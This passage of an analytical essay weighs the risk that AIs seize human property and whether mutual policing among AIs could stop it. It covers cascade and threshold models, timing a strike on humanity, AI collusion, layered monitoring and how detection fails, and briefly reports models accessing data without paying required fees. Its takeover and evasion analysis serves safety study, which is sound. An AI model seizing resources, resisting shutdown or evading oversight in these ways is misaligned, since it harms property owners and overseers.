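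All of this falls far short of expropriation, since nobody lost land, savings or a company. In the October cases, the conduct most like theft was accessing data without paying the required fee, and the data were already public. The models were mostly trying to finish tasks people had given them, and they had no savings to increase or protect. The October cases also can't be used to check Filan's 0.5% because, as Search Engine Journal notes, the report covers only Anthropic's own models and does not measure how often AI agents elsewhere behave this way.

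## Whether one seizure would lead to others

Filan's 0.5% leaves out what would happen after a first seizure. He thought broken property rights are hard to restore, and Assadi added on AXRP that a breach can set off "a kind of chain reaction". If they are right, a fairly small first seizure could lead to takeover.

In a cascade, each seizure makes further seizures more likely. A successful seizure could show other AIs that it can be done, and perhaps which bank or land registry is easiest to fool. If the culprit keeps the money, other AIs will expect less punishment, and investigators busy with earlier cases have less time for new ones. The victims lose resources they could have used to protect their remaining property, such as money for lawyers or guards. An AI that expects others to take the rest anyway may also decide to act first. But a seizure can also alarm other owners into defending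 the property system, so it won't necessarily lead to more theft overall.

The Cherokee case looks like a cascade, because Jackson's seizure followed the settlers' smaller ones. But Assadi also gave examples of seizures that stopped partway. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility after the conquest of Mexico, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India and lost them only in 1948.

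### How many seizures follow from the first

Let *R* be the average number of further successful seizures that each seizure prompts. The first one prompts *R* others, those prompt *R*² between them, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

That comes to 2 seizures if *R* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. If *R* is above 1, each round is larger than the last on average, and the process can keep growing until nothing is left to take or something changes. It can still die out early if the first few seizures happen not to prompt any others.

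The chance of a runaway cascade depends on how the number of further seizures prompted varies from one seizure to the next. The simplest assumption is that this number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events occur when their average, here R, is fixed. A cascade dies out only if every seizure prompted by the first one starts a chain that itself dies out, so the chance *q* that it runs away satisfies q = 1 − e^(−Rq).

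| *R* | Average total, including the first seizure | Chance of a runaway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | none |
| 0.9 | 10 | none |
| 1.1 | no limit | 18% |
| 1.5 | no limit | 58% |
| 2 | no limit | 80% |

An average can be misleading here. When *R* is 0.9, the first seizure prompts no others 41% of the time, but about 4% of the time there are fifty or more seizures in total. For people who own property, that many in quick succession might be as bad as a runaway.

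Since *R* includes only successful attempts, it equals the number of attempts each seizure prompts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If other AIs foil 99 in every 100 attempts, a seizure has to prompt more than a hundred attempts before *R* exceeds 1. If the policing AIs become overstretched and one attempt in ten succeeds, eleven attempts are enough. Mutual policing therefore makes a first seizure less likely and also makes it less likely to spread.

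In the earlier example, a thousand independent AIs make five attempts on average. If every attempt succeeds and *R* is 1.5, the chance that at least one attempt starts a runaway cascade is 95%. If policing stops 99% of the initial attempts, the chance falls to 2.9%, even if *R* somehow stays at 1.5.

The chance of a runaway cascade also depends on the Poisson assumption. If each seizure had a 10% chance of prompting fifteen more and otherwise prompted none, *R* would still be 1.5, but the chance of a runaway cascade would be only about 6%. Copies of one model might produce this pattern because they tend to act alike. Such a cascade would start less often but grow much faster, leaving less time to respond.

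Nobody has measured *R* for AIs, and there is no reason to think it would stay constant. It would fall if banks fixed the weakness the first thief used, and rise if people stopped believing that courts could enforce anything.

### When each AI waits for others

AIs may also differ in how much encouragement they need. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter built a model of riots, strikes and other group behaviour around such differences. He gave each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must join before that person does. Joining a riot becomes safer as it grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. People with more to lose from an arrest wait for a bigger crowd.

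Granovetter imagined a hundred people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and so on until all hundred are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in.

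The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Observers could easily misjudge AIs in the same way. If one AI empties a pension fund and no others follow, the others may respect property, or it may just be that none of them has a threshold of 1. In the second case, adding a single model with that threshold could turn the next theft into a cascade.

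Small differences also matter in less contrived crowds. Granovetter considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. The riot stops at about four people if the standard deviation is 12, but practically everyone joins if it is 12.5. No developer could measure the thresholds of a population of AIs precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

In Granovetter's model, people join a riot as soon as the number of rioters reaches their threshold, and only then. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) makes behaviour slightly random and also lets people leave the riot. A person whose threshold has just been reached has a 50% chance of taking part, and the chance falls smoothly when fewer people have joined. At one of the noise levels used, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees a single rioter has a 45% chance of joining at each step. Cascades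 therefore often got past gaps between thresholds that would have stopped them in Granovetter's model. A riot could also begin in a group where nobody had a threshold of 0. These effects were stronger in larger groups.

At the same noise level, a person who would normally wait for 26 others out of a hundred has about a 0.5% chance of acting when nobody else has. Filan's figure could therefore describe an AI that almost never steals on its own but would probably join in once a quarter of the others had. Watching such an AI while no others were stealing would reveal the 0.5% but not the threshold. Random actions may also be more dangerous when they involve property than in a riot, because a rioter can go home, but money that an AI has moved out of a fund stays gone until someone recovers it.

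### Striking before others do

Thresholds can come from fear as well as from safety in numbers. Suppose an AI's savings and future earnings are worth 100 to it if the property system survives, but only 20 if other AIs bring the system down. If it seizes what it can now, it ends up with 50 either way. When it thinks the chance of collapse is *c*, holding back is worth 100 − 80c on average, so seizing is better once *c* exceeds 62.5%. A theft elsewhere that raises its estimate from 50% to 70% would therefore lead it to seize, even though its goals haven't changed. Depositors in a bank run reason this way, and their withdrawals can ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived.

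The example also gives some support to Assadi's proposal. If a surviving system is worth 200 to the AI, it holds back until *c* reaches 83%. Wealthier AIs would therefore be harder to panic, as long as the gains from seizing property did not grow as fast as their wealth.

Pre-emption takes a harsher form if each AI wants control of everything, because the AIs then threaten one another as much as they threaten humans. An AI that waits grows stronger but also faces more rivals. Suppose an AI has a 2% chance of defeating humanity today, and this chance doubles every year. If it succeeds, it must then fight all its rivals, and each contender is equally likely to win. If the number of contenders grows by half each year, the AI's overall odds improve with time, and it does best to wait five or six years, until victory over humanity is nearly certain. If the number of contenders triples each year,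 its overall odds are best now, and it does best to strike at once, even though its attack on humanity has a 98% chance of failing.

AIs that improve slowly therefore have the most reason to attack early. So does an old version whose developer is about to replace it with one that has different goals. This assumes that only one AI can win, which doesn't fit the AIs in Assadi's proposal well. An AI that wants a secure income can live alongside others that want the same, so the example with savings is more relevant to them.

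Early strikes could make humans safer or less safe, depending on whether people have time to learn from them. Most would fail, and each failure would be a warning. If people learned enough from every failure to halve the next attempt's chance of success, a series of attempts starting at 2% would have a total chance of success below 4%, however long it ran. Without any learning, 35 independent attempts at 2% each would have about an even chance of producing at least one success. Early strikes are therefore probably good for humans while AIs are weak and the attempts come one at a time. If the panic begins when the AIs are already strong, or they all move in the same week, people have no time to learn and pre-emptive strikes increase the danger.

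### Systems that fail together

A cascade can also happen without AIs copying or fearing one another. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes one way. Christiano thought that training might produce systems that seek influence, and that these systems would do well in training because behaving well is an effective way to gain influence. At first they would make themselves useful and look harmless. Now and then one would fail badly. An automated company might "take the money and run", or an automated police force might start seizing resources to avoid being shut down.

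Christiano expected people to understand the general danger but struggle to judge its size. If they dealt well with small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for stronger precautions. This is a problem for the hopeful view of early strikes, which relies on people responding to minor warnings.

Eventually, in his account, society depends so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many failed together. Influence-seeking systems then have a stronger incentive to secure their position after a breakdown than to protect their standing before it. The breakdown would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems respond badly to the initial shock and make it worse. Other systems then face conditions unlike those they were trained for, and more of them fail. Frightened people also make mistakes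 that add to the disorder.

Punishing the first culprit would do little to stop this kind of cascade, because the disruption itself causes the later failures. An AI could start seizing property without knowing that another had done so. Christiano did not estimate how likely any of this was. He said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and that any precise picture of a catastrophe was bound to be unlikely. His essay shows how a cascade could happen, but it is not evidence that *R* would be above 1.

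### Governments and foreign companies

The evidence is better for governments that seized foreign companies. *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries* (Kennedy, 1992) reports 598 acts of expropriation in 79 developing countries between 1960 and 1985. One act covers all the firms that a government forced owners in one industry to give up in one year, so taking 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka could count as a single act. Seizures count whether or not the owners received fair payment. Expropriation began to rise by the mid-1960s, was highest in the 1970s and dropped sharply after 1980.

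Of the more than 300 governments that held power in those countries, just 28 carried out 374 of the acts. Most of these 28 came to power through coups, revolutions or violent struggles for independence, in countries where foreigners had a dominant role. Kennedy argued that they also encouraged other governments, which were more selective about what they took. The other governments carried out 224 acts. Even if all of those were responses to the 28, each of the 374 acts prompted only 0.6 acts by other governments on average. But the 28 may also have copied one another, so this does not prove that *R* was below 1.

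The oil industry provides a more direct test. *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization* (Kobrin, 1985) argues that each takeover gave other governments information about how much power the oil companies still had. When Mexico nationalized its oil in 1938 and Iran did so in 1951, the companies shut them out of international markets, which discouraged other countries from nationalizing. By the time North African governments took over oil production in 1971, the companies' sanctions no longer worked, and more nationalizations followed. Kobrin found the data consistent with this explanation.

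This suggests that whether others follow a seizure depends more on the response to it than on the seizure itself. The companies did not prevent the Mexican and Iranian takeovers, but other governments saw the losses that Mexico and Iran suffered as a result. If AIs reacted in the same way, mutual policing could hold back a cascade without stopping every theft, as long as the first few thieves clearly ended up worse off. The North African case shows how quickly that protection can disappear once everyone sees that punishment no longer works.

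Shared causes make it hard to tell how much governments influenced one another. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, found that governments were more likely to nationalize oil when prices were high and political institutions were weak. High prices tempt many governments at once, so a wave of nationalizations can occur without any imitation. The statistical model in Mahdavi (2014), *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, covered 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005 and included both oil prices and the number of nationalizations in the previous year. After the price jump of 1973–74, the model's estimated chance of nationalization rose from 35% to 62% for Qatar and from 9% to 34% for Gabon.

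Earlier nationalizations still helped predict later ones after Mahdavi controlled for prices. The association was strongest after one year, had mostly disappeared after two, and was stronger among countries in the same region. This is moderately good evidence of a real cascade, although Mahdavi does not claim to have proved causation. AIs could go through the same process in hours, because they can learn of a seizure and act on it far faster than a government can draft a law.

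### Why the wave ended

Kennedy sets out four explanations for the decline that Kobrin had offered in a 1984 article. By 1976, governments had already taken almost all the foreign-owned mines and oilfields that mattered most to them. Memories of colonial rule were fading. Governments had also become better at regulating foreign companies, so they could control these companies without owning them. Finally, rising debts made governments more dependent on foreign capital.

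Kennedy accepted most of this but doubted the last point, because resentment of foreign influence had driven the seizures and debt could revive that resentment. He also noted that Iran's government had unusually strong control over foreign companies before the revolution, yet the new regime seized them on a massive scale in 1979–80. Peru came close to a new round of seizures in the 1980s. Alan García's government took over an American oil company and then, in 1987, the country's own banks. Foreign banks feared that they would be next, but they kept their branches. By then, governments elsewhere were selling companies, and Kennedy thought that this example discouraged seizures just as earlier examples had encouraged them.

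Later counts support the view that the wave had ended, but they don't rule out its return. Minor (1994) found that seizures remained rare between 1980 and 1992, while many developing countries adopted legal protections for foreign investors. *Expropriation of foreign direct investments* (Hajzler, 2012) extended the record to 2006 and found that seizures were still less common than in the 1970s but had increased since the mid-1990s, especially in mining and oil. Their timing followed mineral prices.

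Some of these explanations would not reassure humans living among AIs. If a cascade stops because little is left to take, the victims have already lost most of their property. AIs might also stop seizing property because they had found easier ways to control it. The need for foreign capital is closest to Assadi's argument, in which AIs leave human property alone to keep capital markets working. But foreign investors could refuse to lend to a government that had seized their property, whereas the humans in Assadi's argument may have nothing left that AIs want to borrow.

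The record counts against a strong version of Filan's claim that broken property rights are hard to restore. Within about twenty years of the peak, many of the governments that had seized companies were competing for foreign investment. But restoring confidence in ownership is different from returning what was taken. When Argentina privatized its telephone company around 1990, two foreign-led consortia bought significant control. A property system can recover this way, by attracting new owners with money to invest, while those who lost their property get nothing back.

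## Whether other AIs could stop an attempt

Mutual policing can fail even if every honest AI wants to help, because the honest AIs may notice a theft too late or lack the strength to stop it. The more AIs there are, the larger the share of attempts they must stop to keep the risk low. Suppose each AI independently has a 0.5% chance of attempting a seizure, and 99% of attempts are stopped. The chance that at least one succeeds is 4.9% with a thousand AIs and 99.3% with 100,000, because the larger group makes 500 attempts on average, of which five succeed.

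| Number of AIs | Average number of attempts | Chance of at least one success if the others stop 99% | Share they must stop to keep that chance near 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 39% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 99.3% | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | over 99.99% | 99.999% |

But new AIs can help stop attempts as well as make them. A larger population is safer if the share of attempts that succeed falls faster than the number of attempts grows.

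### Strength in numbers

Mckay Jensen's blog post *“Redundant” AI alignment* models this trade-off. Jensen considers creating many AIs, telling each to look after a different person, and relying on the others to restrain any that goes out of control. Going out of control here means turning against humanity's interests in general, which is broader than taking property, but the same reasoning applies to a seizure.

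The model has *n* AIs. Each has a strength drawn at random from the same distribution and a chance *p* of going out of control. A function *C* gives the strength that the other AIs can use against one that goes out of control, and they shut it down if *C* is greater than that AI's strength. Jensen works through four versions of *C*.

The most pessimistic version counts only the strongest of the other AIs, so an offender escapes only if it is the strongest AI of all. The risk is therefore the chance that the strongest AI goes out of control. If *p* is 5% for every AI, the risk is 5% whether there are ten AIs or ten thousand. Small chances don't add up here, because a stronger AI always stops the weaker offenders. Adding AIs doesn't reduce the risk either, and it raises the risk if stronger AIs are more likely to go out of control, because the strongest AI in a larger group tends to be stronger.

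If the AIs cooperate perfectly, *C* is the sum of their strengths, and an offender has to match all the others combined. If strengths are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the chance that some AI is at least as strong as all the others combined is 1/(n − 1)!, which is one in two for three AIs, one in 24 for five and one in 362,880 for ten. With *p* at 5%, the risk from ten AIs would be about one in seven million.

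AIs that cooperate lose some of their combined strength because they have to share information and agree on a plan. Jensen represents this loss by dividing the combined strength of *M* helpers by *M^c*. Cooperation is perfect when *c* is 0, and AIs gain nothing from working together when *c* is 1 or more. The helpers form whichever group has the most strength after this division. For example, suppose an AI of strength 5 faces two of strength 3. With perfect cooperation, the two have a strength of 6 and stop it. If *c* is 0.5, they have 6/√2, or about 4.2, and fail to stop it. A third helper of strength 3 would bring them to about 5.2, which is just enough.

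Imperfect cooperation matters a great deal when the offender is much stronger than any of its opponents. If the offender is ten times as strong as each opponent, matching it takes ten opponents with perfect cooperation, a hundred if *c* is 0.5, ten thousand if it is 0.75, and ten billion if it is 0.9. Assadi and Filan did not specify how unequal "comparable" AIs could be, and in this model the answer depends mostly on *c*. A million equal AIs with a *c* of 0.5 could hold back one nearly a thousand times as strong as any of them.

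The last version multiplies the helpers' combined strength by a factor *a*, which is below 1 if escaping is easier than catching. With *a* at 0.9, the three helpers in the example have a combined strength of only 4.7, so the AI of strength 5 now escapes. A low *a* can also let several AIs escape instead of only the strongest, and a high enough *a* may prevent any of them from escaping. Jensen expects *a* to be below 1, because an AI can hide its intentions until the best moment to act.

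### What the model predicts

Jensen chose a range of plausible values for each input. The chance *p* averages 5% but could be considerably higher, *c* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and *a* is centred on about 0.37. Strengths follow a log-normal distribution, in which a few AIs are far stronger than the rest. Such a distribution arises when each improvement multiplies an AI's capability instead of adding a fixed amount.

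Early on, when the AIs are still fairly similar, an AI stronger than 84% of the others is about 2.7 times as strong as the median AI. Jensen reports that the risk is then 95% likely to be at most 15% with ten AIs, and at most 1% with two hundred. After many rounds of improvement, an AI of the same rank is about 24 times as strong as the median, and risks above 10% remain quite likely even with two hundred AIs.

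The early figures are hard to reconcile with the inputs. At the middle values of *c* and *a*, the combined effective strength of the other 199 AIs would typically be only about two-thirds that of the strongest one. The risk should then be at least the chance that the strongest AI goes out of control, which averages 5%. With ten AIs, the strongest two or three could typically avoid being stopped. Bounds as low as Jensen's would require easier cooperation, or a smaller advantage for the offender, than the post assumes.

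The overall pattern is more believable than the specific figures. Having many AIs helps when they are similar and can cooperate easily, and it helps less as the differences between them grow. Jensen's summary on the forum LessWrong, *redundant ai alignment*, concludes that the strategy would probably help at first, become less effective over time, and under some assumptions do harm. This is awkward for Assadi's argument, which depends on AI progress continuing for a long time. If that progress compounds at different rates for different AIs, it gradually weakens their ability to police each other.

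### What the model leaves out

In the model, each AI has only one opportunity to go out of control. Even if the risk were only 1% in each generation of AIs, the cumulative risk would reach 39% over fifty generations.

Jensen also treats *p* as constant for simplicity, but suspects that it rises with capability. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that it would, because humans can supervise a weak AI effectively, but a stronger one can find more ways to manipulate its supervisors. Jensen replied that the model is meant for AIs too advanced for people to supervise well, and suggested assuming a rising *p* to see how bad things could get.

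Competition could raise *p* too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, reports that safety is lower when competitors are evenly matched, because a developer far ahead of its rivals can afford to spend more on it. Mutual policing works best among evenly matched AIs, but the rivalry that keeps them evenly matched may also make each one more dangerous.

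The most serious omission is conspiracy. Jensen's offender always acts alone against the combined strength of everyone else, though the post acknowledges that errant AIs might hide their plans and help one another. Among ten equally strong AIs that cooperate perfectly, one offender would have no chance against the other nine, but six conspirators would defeat the other four. If each AI had an independent 5% chance of going out of control, the chance of six or more doing so would be less than three in a million. That figure is unreliable if the AIs share a flaw or can recruit each other, because their failures would no longer be independent.

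Easy cooperation among AIs is therefore less reassuring than the model suggests, because the same ability to exchange information and agree on a plan would also help AIs seize property together. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs smart enough to matter would probably collude. They imagine a few children governing a city of sociopaths who start out divided into feuding factions. The children could reward informers from a chest of treasure, but only until the sociopaths were able to take the chest.

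This is a good objection to relying on AIs whose only stake in the property system is what humans pay them. It is weaker against Assadi, who expects AIs to protect their own savings as well. But it shows that the balance of strength can shift quickly. In the group of ten, a six-to-four lead for the police disappears when one AI defects, because the police lose a member and the thieves gain one.

### Whether the attacker has the advantage

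Jensen's *a* is a guess about what military writers call the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) measure it by dividing what the defender spends by the least an attacker must spend to reach a given level of success. They note that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can walk around the half wall. In 1940, Germany went around France's Maginot Line fortifications by invading through Belgium.

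In some models of invasions and cyberattacks, as both sides spend more, the attacker gains at first by finding gaps, and the defender gains later by closing nearly all of them. Suppose a bank's software has a hundred flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them. If that chance is 1%, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. If it is 50%, the attacker is practically certain to find one. At 99%, the attacker's chance is back to 63%, and at 99.9% it is below 10%. Better AI on both sides could therefore make property less safe for a long time before making it safer.

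*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that even that eventual safety assumes companies will invest in defence, since an attacker who spends something will beat a defender who spends nothing. An AI trying to seize human property would probably start with a poorly defended target, such as a pension fund that still runs old software.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less planning than defending everything. In Jensen's terms, the police bear the cooperation cost *c*, which a lone thief avoids.

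In some fields, more investment might never give the defender the advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the conditions under which it would. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a biological example, in which even a very capable AI may struggle to find cures for poisons that a somewhat weaker one designed. An AI with such a weapon could openly demand property instead of hacking a bank, and the stronger AIs might have no way to protect the owners.

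No single figure for *a* can cover all of these cases. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University reaches a similar conclusion about computer networks in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), because the balance depends on whether one measures how often attacks happen, how much damage they do or how difficult they are. With property, for instance, thieves might often break into accounts but rarely manage to keep what they take.

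### Layers of defence

Several defences in a row could together stop 99.99% of attempts, even if none could do so alone. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculated the effect of such layering. If each of *k* layers fails with probability *q*, one attacker gets through all of them with probability *q^k*, which replaces *p* in the formula for independent chances and falls exponentially as layers are added. If each layer fails 43% of the time, ten layers would hold the chance that any of five attackers succeeds to about 0.1%. Six such layers would stop more than 99% of attempts, eleven would stop 99.99% and fourteen would stop 99.999%. If the population of AIs grew a thousandfold, about eight more of these layers would compensate.

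Layered checks are probably the best reason to think that AIs could police a very large population of other AIs. A transfer from a pension fund, for example, might have to pass the fund's own monitor, the bank, a payment network and the recipient's bank. But the layers work only if the AIs running them don't share blind spots.

Attackers may also learn from failure. Lohn considers 100,000 attackers facing 15 layers. Each layer takes an average of about 20 tries to break and then stays broken for that attacker. Every try carries a 5% chance of detection. The chance that at least one attacker breaks through all the layers undetected is just under 5%. Doubling the number of layers reduces it to about one in 50 million, but halving the chance of detection makes a successful attack practically certain. A modest error in estimating the chance of detection could therefore be disastrous.

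Lohn assumes that defenders who catch an attacker repair every layer it had broken, and that attackers do not share what they learn. Both assumptions may be too optimistic when the attackers are AIs. Lohn expects human attackers to keep such knowledge to themselves in case defenders are listening, but copies of one model might trust each other more, or might each find the same weakness without communicating.

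### Speed

AI could make both thieves and police faster. In Lohn's model, speeding up both sides equally does not change the chance that any one attack succeeds, but allows more attacks in the same period. A change in their relative speed matters much more. If defenders take as long, on average, to discover an intruder as the intruder takes to get past one layer of defense, the chance of getting past twenty layers is about one in 490 million. If discovery takes twice as long, the chance rises to about one in 22,000.

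Defenders can slow an attacker down. Lohn mentions requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting the rate of transfers and locking accounts, and adds that attackers often choose to move slowly to avoid setting off alarms. A bank could hold any transfer above a certain size for a week. The delay would inconvenience honest customers, but it would give slower AIs, and even people, time to examine the transfer.

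Physical property is harder to carry off. An AI can falsify a farm's ownership record in a second, but the farm stays where it is, and a court can correct the record the following month. The police may therefore not need to stop a seizure of land or factories as it happens, but they do need to stay stronger than the thief until the property is recovered. They may not manage this if the thief uses what it stole to grow stronger.

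### Noticing the attempt

All of this assumes that the AIs doing the policing can tell a seizure from ordinary business. Suppose 100,000 AIs carry out 100 million transactions, of which 500 are attempted seizures. A monitor that wrongly flags one honest transaction in a thousand would raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in two hundred would be real. Lohn suggests that AI could make alarms cheaper to investigate, which would let defenders use more sensitive ones. That would help more against clumsy thefts than against a theft made up of steps that each look legal, such as buying a company, replacing its directors and then changing the terms on which it pays its human shareholders.

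To stop an attempt, other AIs also need to know which AI is responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker turned out to be a key need. This would be even harder if the culprit were one of a million identical copies, or had made the evidence point to a rival.

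Police AIs would find it much harder to stop an AI that has already spread across the world's computers. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers sending specialized AIs to hunt it down. He judges the idea speculative, uncertain to work against a sophisticated opponent, and liable to produce hunters that get out of control themselves. His other options are a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and a global internet shutdown, either of which would destroy or make unusable much of the property the police AIs were meant to protect.

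John Wentworth's *Godzilla Strategies* (2022) objects to relying on one AI to restrain another, comparing it to asking Godzilla to fight Mega-Godzilla. It argues that unexpected problems always arise, and that people who depend on the AIs themselves to notice these problems cannot recover when the AIs miss one. The objection is strong for a takeover, after which humans could not correct anything, but weaker for a smaller theft. The owners of an emptied pension fund, for example, will notice the missing money even if no AI tells them.

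Good policing should also reduce the number of attempts, since an AI that expects to fail has less reason to try. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) suggests that peace probably requires every advanced AI to expect to lose by confronting humans, because a single exception could destabilize the whole system. Reliable policing is one way to create that expectation, even among AIs that would take everything if they could.

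But deterrence also changes which attempts are made. AIs that judge their chances well will hold back unless they have found a weakness that the policing AIs don't know about. A stopping rate measured on thefts that were never likely to work could therefore be much too high for attempts that exploit such a weakness. If the policing AIs stop 999 careless attempts and miss one that an AI spent years preparing, their 99.9% success rate is very weak evidence of how they would do against the next AI that prepares as carefully.

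## Why AIs might want to stop one another

An AI that could stop another AI from seizing human property may still not do so, because intervening takes resources and the property belongs to somebody else. People who expect AIs to intervene anyway usually argue that it is in an AI's own interest, because letting others rob humans makes its own savings less safe.

### Why a majority might keep the law

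In a world of many agents with no law against theft, where no agent is stronger than all the others combined, the strongest coalition (a group that acts together and splits its gains) can take whatever it likes. Fighting wastes so much that most agents would be better off without it, but the thefts continue because whichever coalition is strongest profits from them. A law can end this if nearly every agent commits in advance to siding with the victim, because an agent strong enough to rob a weak neighbour would then have to face nearly everyone else.

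The law lasts until agents with most of the power abandon it together, which is hard to arrange in secret because any AI the plotters try to recruit could report them. An AI that keeps quiet about the plot also risks punishment, so reporting is usually safer. If each recruit has a 1% chance of reporting, a plot that needs 50 recruits has about a 61% chance of staying secret, and one that needs 500 has less than a 1% chance.

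Mutual policing is good protection if power is spread among many independent AIs. It is much weaker if three AIs hold most of the power, because a plotter then needs to recruit only one or two others. Copies of one model might not need to recruit at all if each can work out what the others will do.

If the plotters succeed, they will belong to a smaller group in which everyone knows that a majority has robbed a minority and got away with it. The next robbery will be easier to organize, because each AI will expect more of the others to join. Many of the winners could then be in the minority that is robbed. A few may be strong enough to feel safe, but they need the others to form a majority, and AIs that feel unsafe will be hard to recruit.

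AIs could have reasons to police one another without being kind. It is hard to tell from human societies how well such policing would work without kindness, because most people would not want to rob the weak even if they could do so safely. Sociopaths mostly obey the law, but this is limited evidence because most of the people around them are not sociopaths.

### Alaska

Assadi thinks Americans already behave this way towards Alaska. Property in the state, excluding federal property, is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. He accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because seizing everything Alaskans own would destroy trust that anyone's property is safe.

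The Alaska example is weak because each of the other Americans would gain so little. Taking $1 trillion from Alaskans would give them about $3,000 each, and a slight worry about the Constitution or a slight distaste for robbery would outweigh that. On AXRP, Filan added that Alaskans would fight back, and that his own position is much like theirs. He doubted that either point would apply to AIs dealing with humans who produce nothing. Assadi replied that insurgents often do serious damage to much stronger opponents, but he did not want to rely on this argument.

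### AIs that expect to become obsolete

Assadi's main reply was that AIs will come in many levels of ability. He imagined three grades, from A, the weakest, to C, the strongest. If the stronger AIs rob humans for being useless, the A AIs will see that they could be next. Filan objected that the A AIs still do useful work, so the others could rob the idle and spare the workers. Assadi answered that the A AIs will one day be idle too and live on their savings as humans do, so a rule that only workers may keep their property would be bad for them.

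This gives AIs a reason to defend human property even if they neither like humans nor trade with them. The AIs might see humans as the first of many generations to do the world's work and then live on their savings.

The argument holds only if progress continues, or at least if AIs don't know when it will stop. Suppose every AI knew which generation would be the last. That generation would have no successors to fear, so it could safely rob all the older ones. The generation before it would expect to lose its savings whatever it did, so it would have no reason to hold back either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to the present.

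Filan raised the possibility that AIs will eventually reach the best possible design. Assadi thought this was a long way off. He suggested that even then, changing fashions could make an AI obsolete, because the AI that is best at making one year's rubber bracelets may not be best at making the next year's. He called this kind of argument very speculative. Upgrades are a more immediate problem, because an AI that expects to keep buying improvements, and so to keep working, has less reason to care what happens to the idle.

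Assadi also argued that even AIs that will never become obsolete have a reason not to rob humans, because weaker AIs could go on strike. Filan imagined a workforce in which the best AIs make up 60%, weaker AIs 40% and humans none. If the best AIs rob the humans, the weaker ones may no longer work for the same wages.

How much this matters depends on how much humans own. Suppose the economy produces 100 a year, of which 40 goes to the weaker AIs in wages, and all property is worth 500. If humans own a tenth of the property, the best AIs gain 50 by seizing it. A 5% rise in the weaker AIs' wages would cost the best AIs 2 a year, so it would take 25 years to cancel the gain. If humans own only a thousandth, the gain is 0.5, and the same wage rise cancels it in three months.

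Filan pointed out that the best AIs might prefer to destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi replied that a computer is easier to break than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck their own data centre. He also expected small, cheap models to remain the best choice for repetitive jobs. In that case, the best AIs would only have to build more of them. Filan thought people would guard computers better as they became more valuable, and both agreed the question was open. A strike would also require the weaker AIs to act together, and each would earn more by working while the others were on strike.

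Human behaviour gives some reason to doubt that the fear of being next is a strong motive. Filan observed that people kill pigs even though AIs may one day be as far above humans as humans are above pigs. Assadi replied that animals kill too, so they do not keep their side of any bargain, and that most people have never wondered what example they are setting for AIs. People who work on AI risk have had more reason to wonder, though, and Filan's impression is that most of them are not vegetarians. (Assadi said he would think about becoming one again.)

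### The evidence from War Communism

Assadi's main historical evidence that expropriation ruins an economy is Soviet Russia from 1918 to 1921. Under War Communism, the Bolshevik government nationalized all industry, trade and commercial property without compensation, cancelled the country's foreign debt and forced farmers to hand over food, according to 1914-1918-online. Assadi said on AXRP that industrial output fell 80%, urban wages about two-thirds and the grain harvest 40%. Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people.

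The figure of 80% for the fall in industry looks too high. SimpleStudy's *Industrial and Agricultural Change*, a set of revision notes for A-level history, puts large-scale industry in 1920 at 21% of its 1913 level, but industry as a whole at 31%. The 80% figure therefore seems to describe large factories, and the fall for all industry was closer to 70%. The notes agree with Assadi that farming fell by 40%.

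A bigger problem is that Russia went through a world war and a civil war between 1913 and 1920. Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*, found that average incomes in 1917 were no more than 20% below their prewar level, a smaller fall than in France or Germany. Incomes then collapsed. By 1919 the average was less than half its 1913 level, according to the economics website VoxEU, and workers in Petrograd were eating about half as much as before the war.

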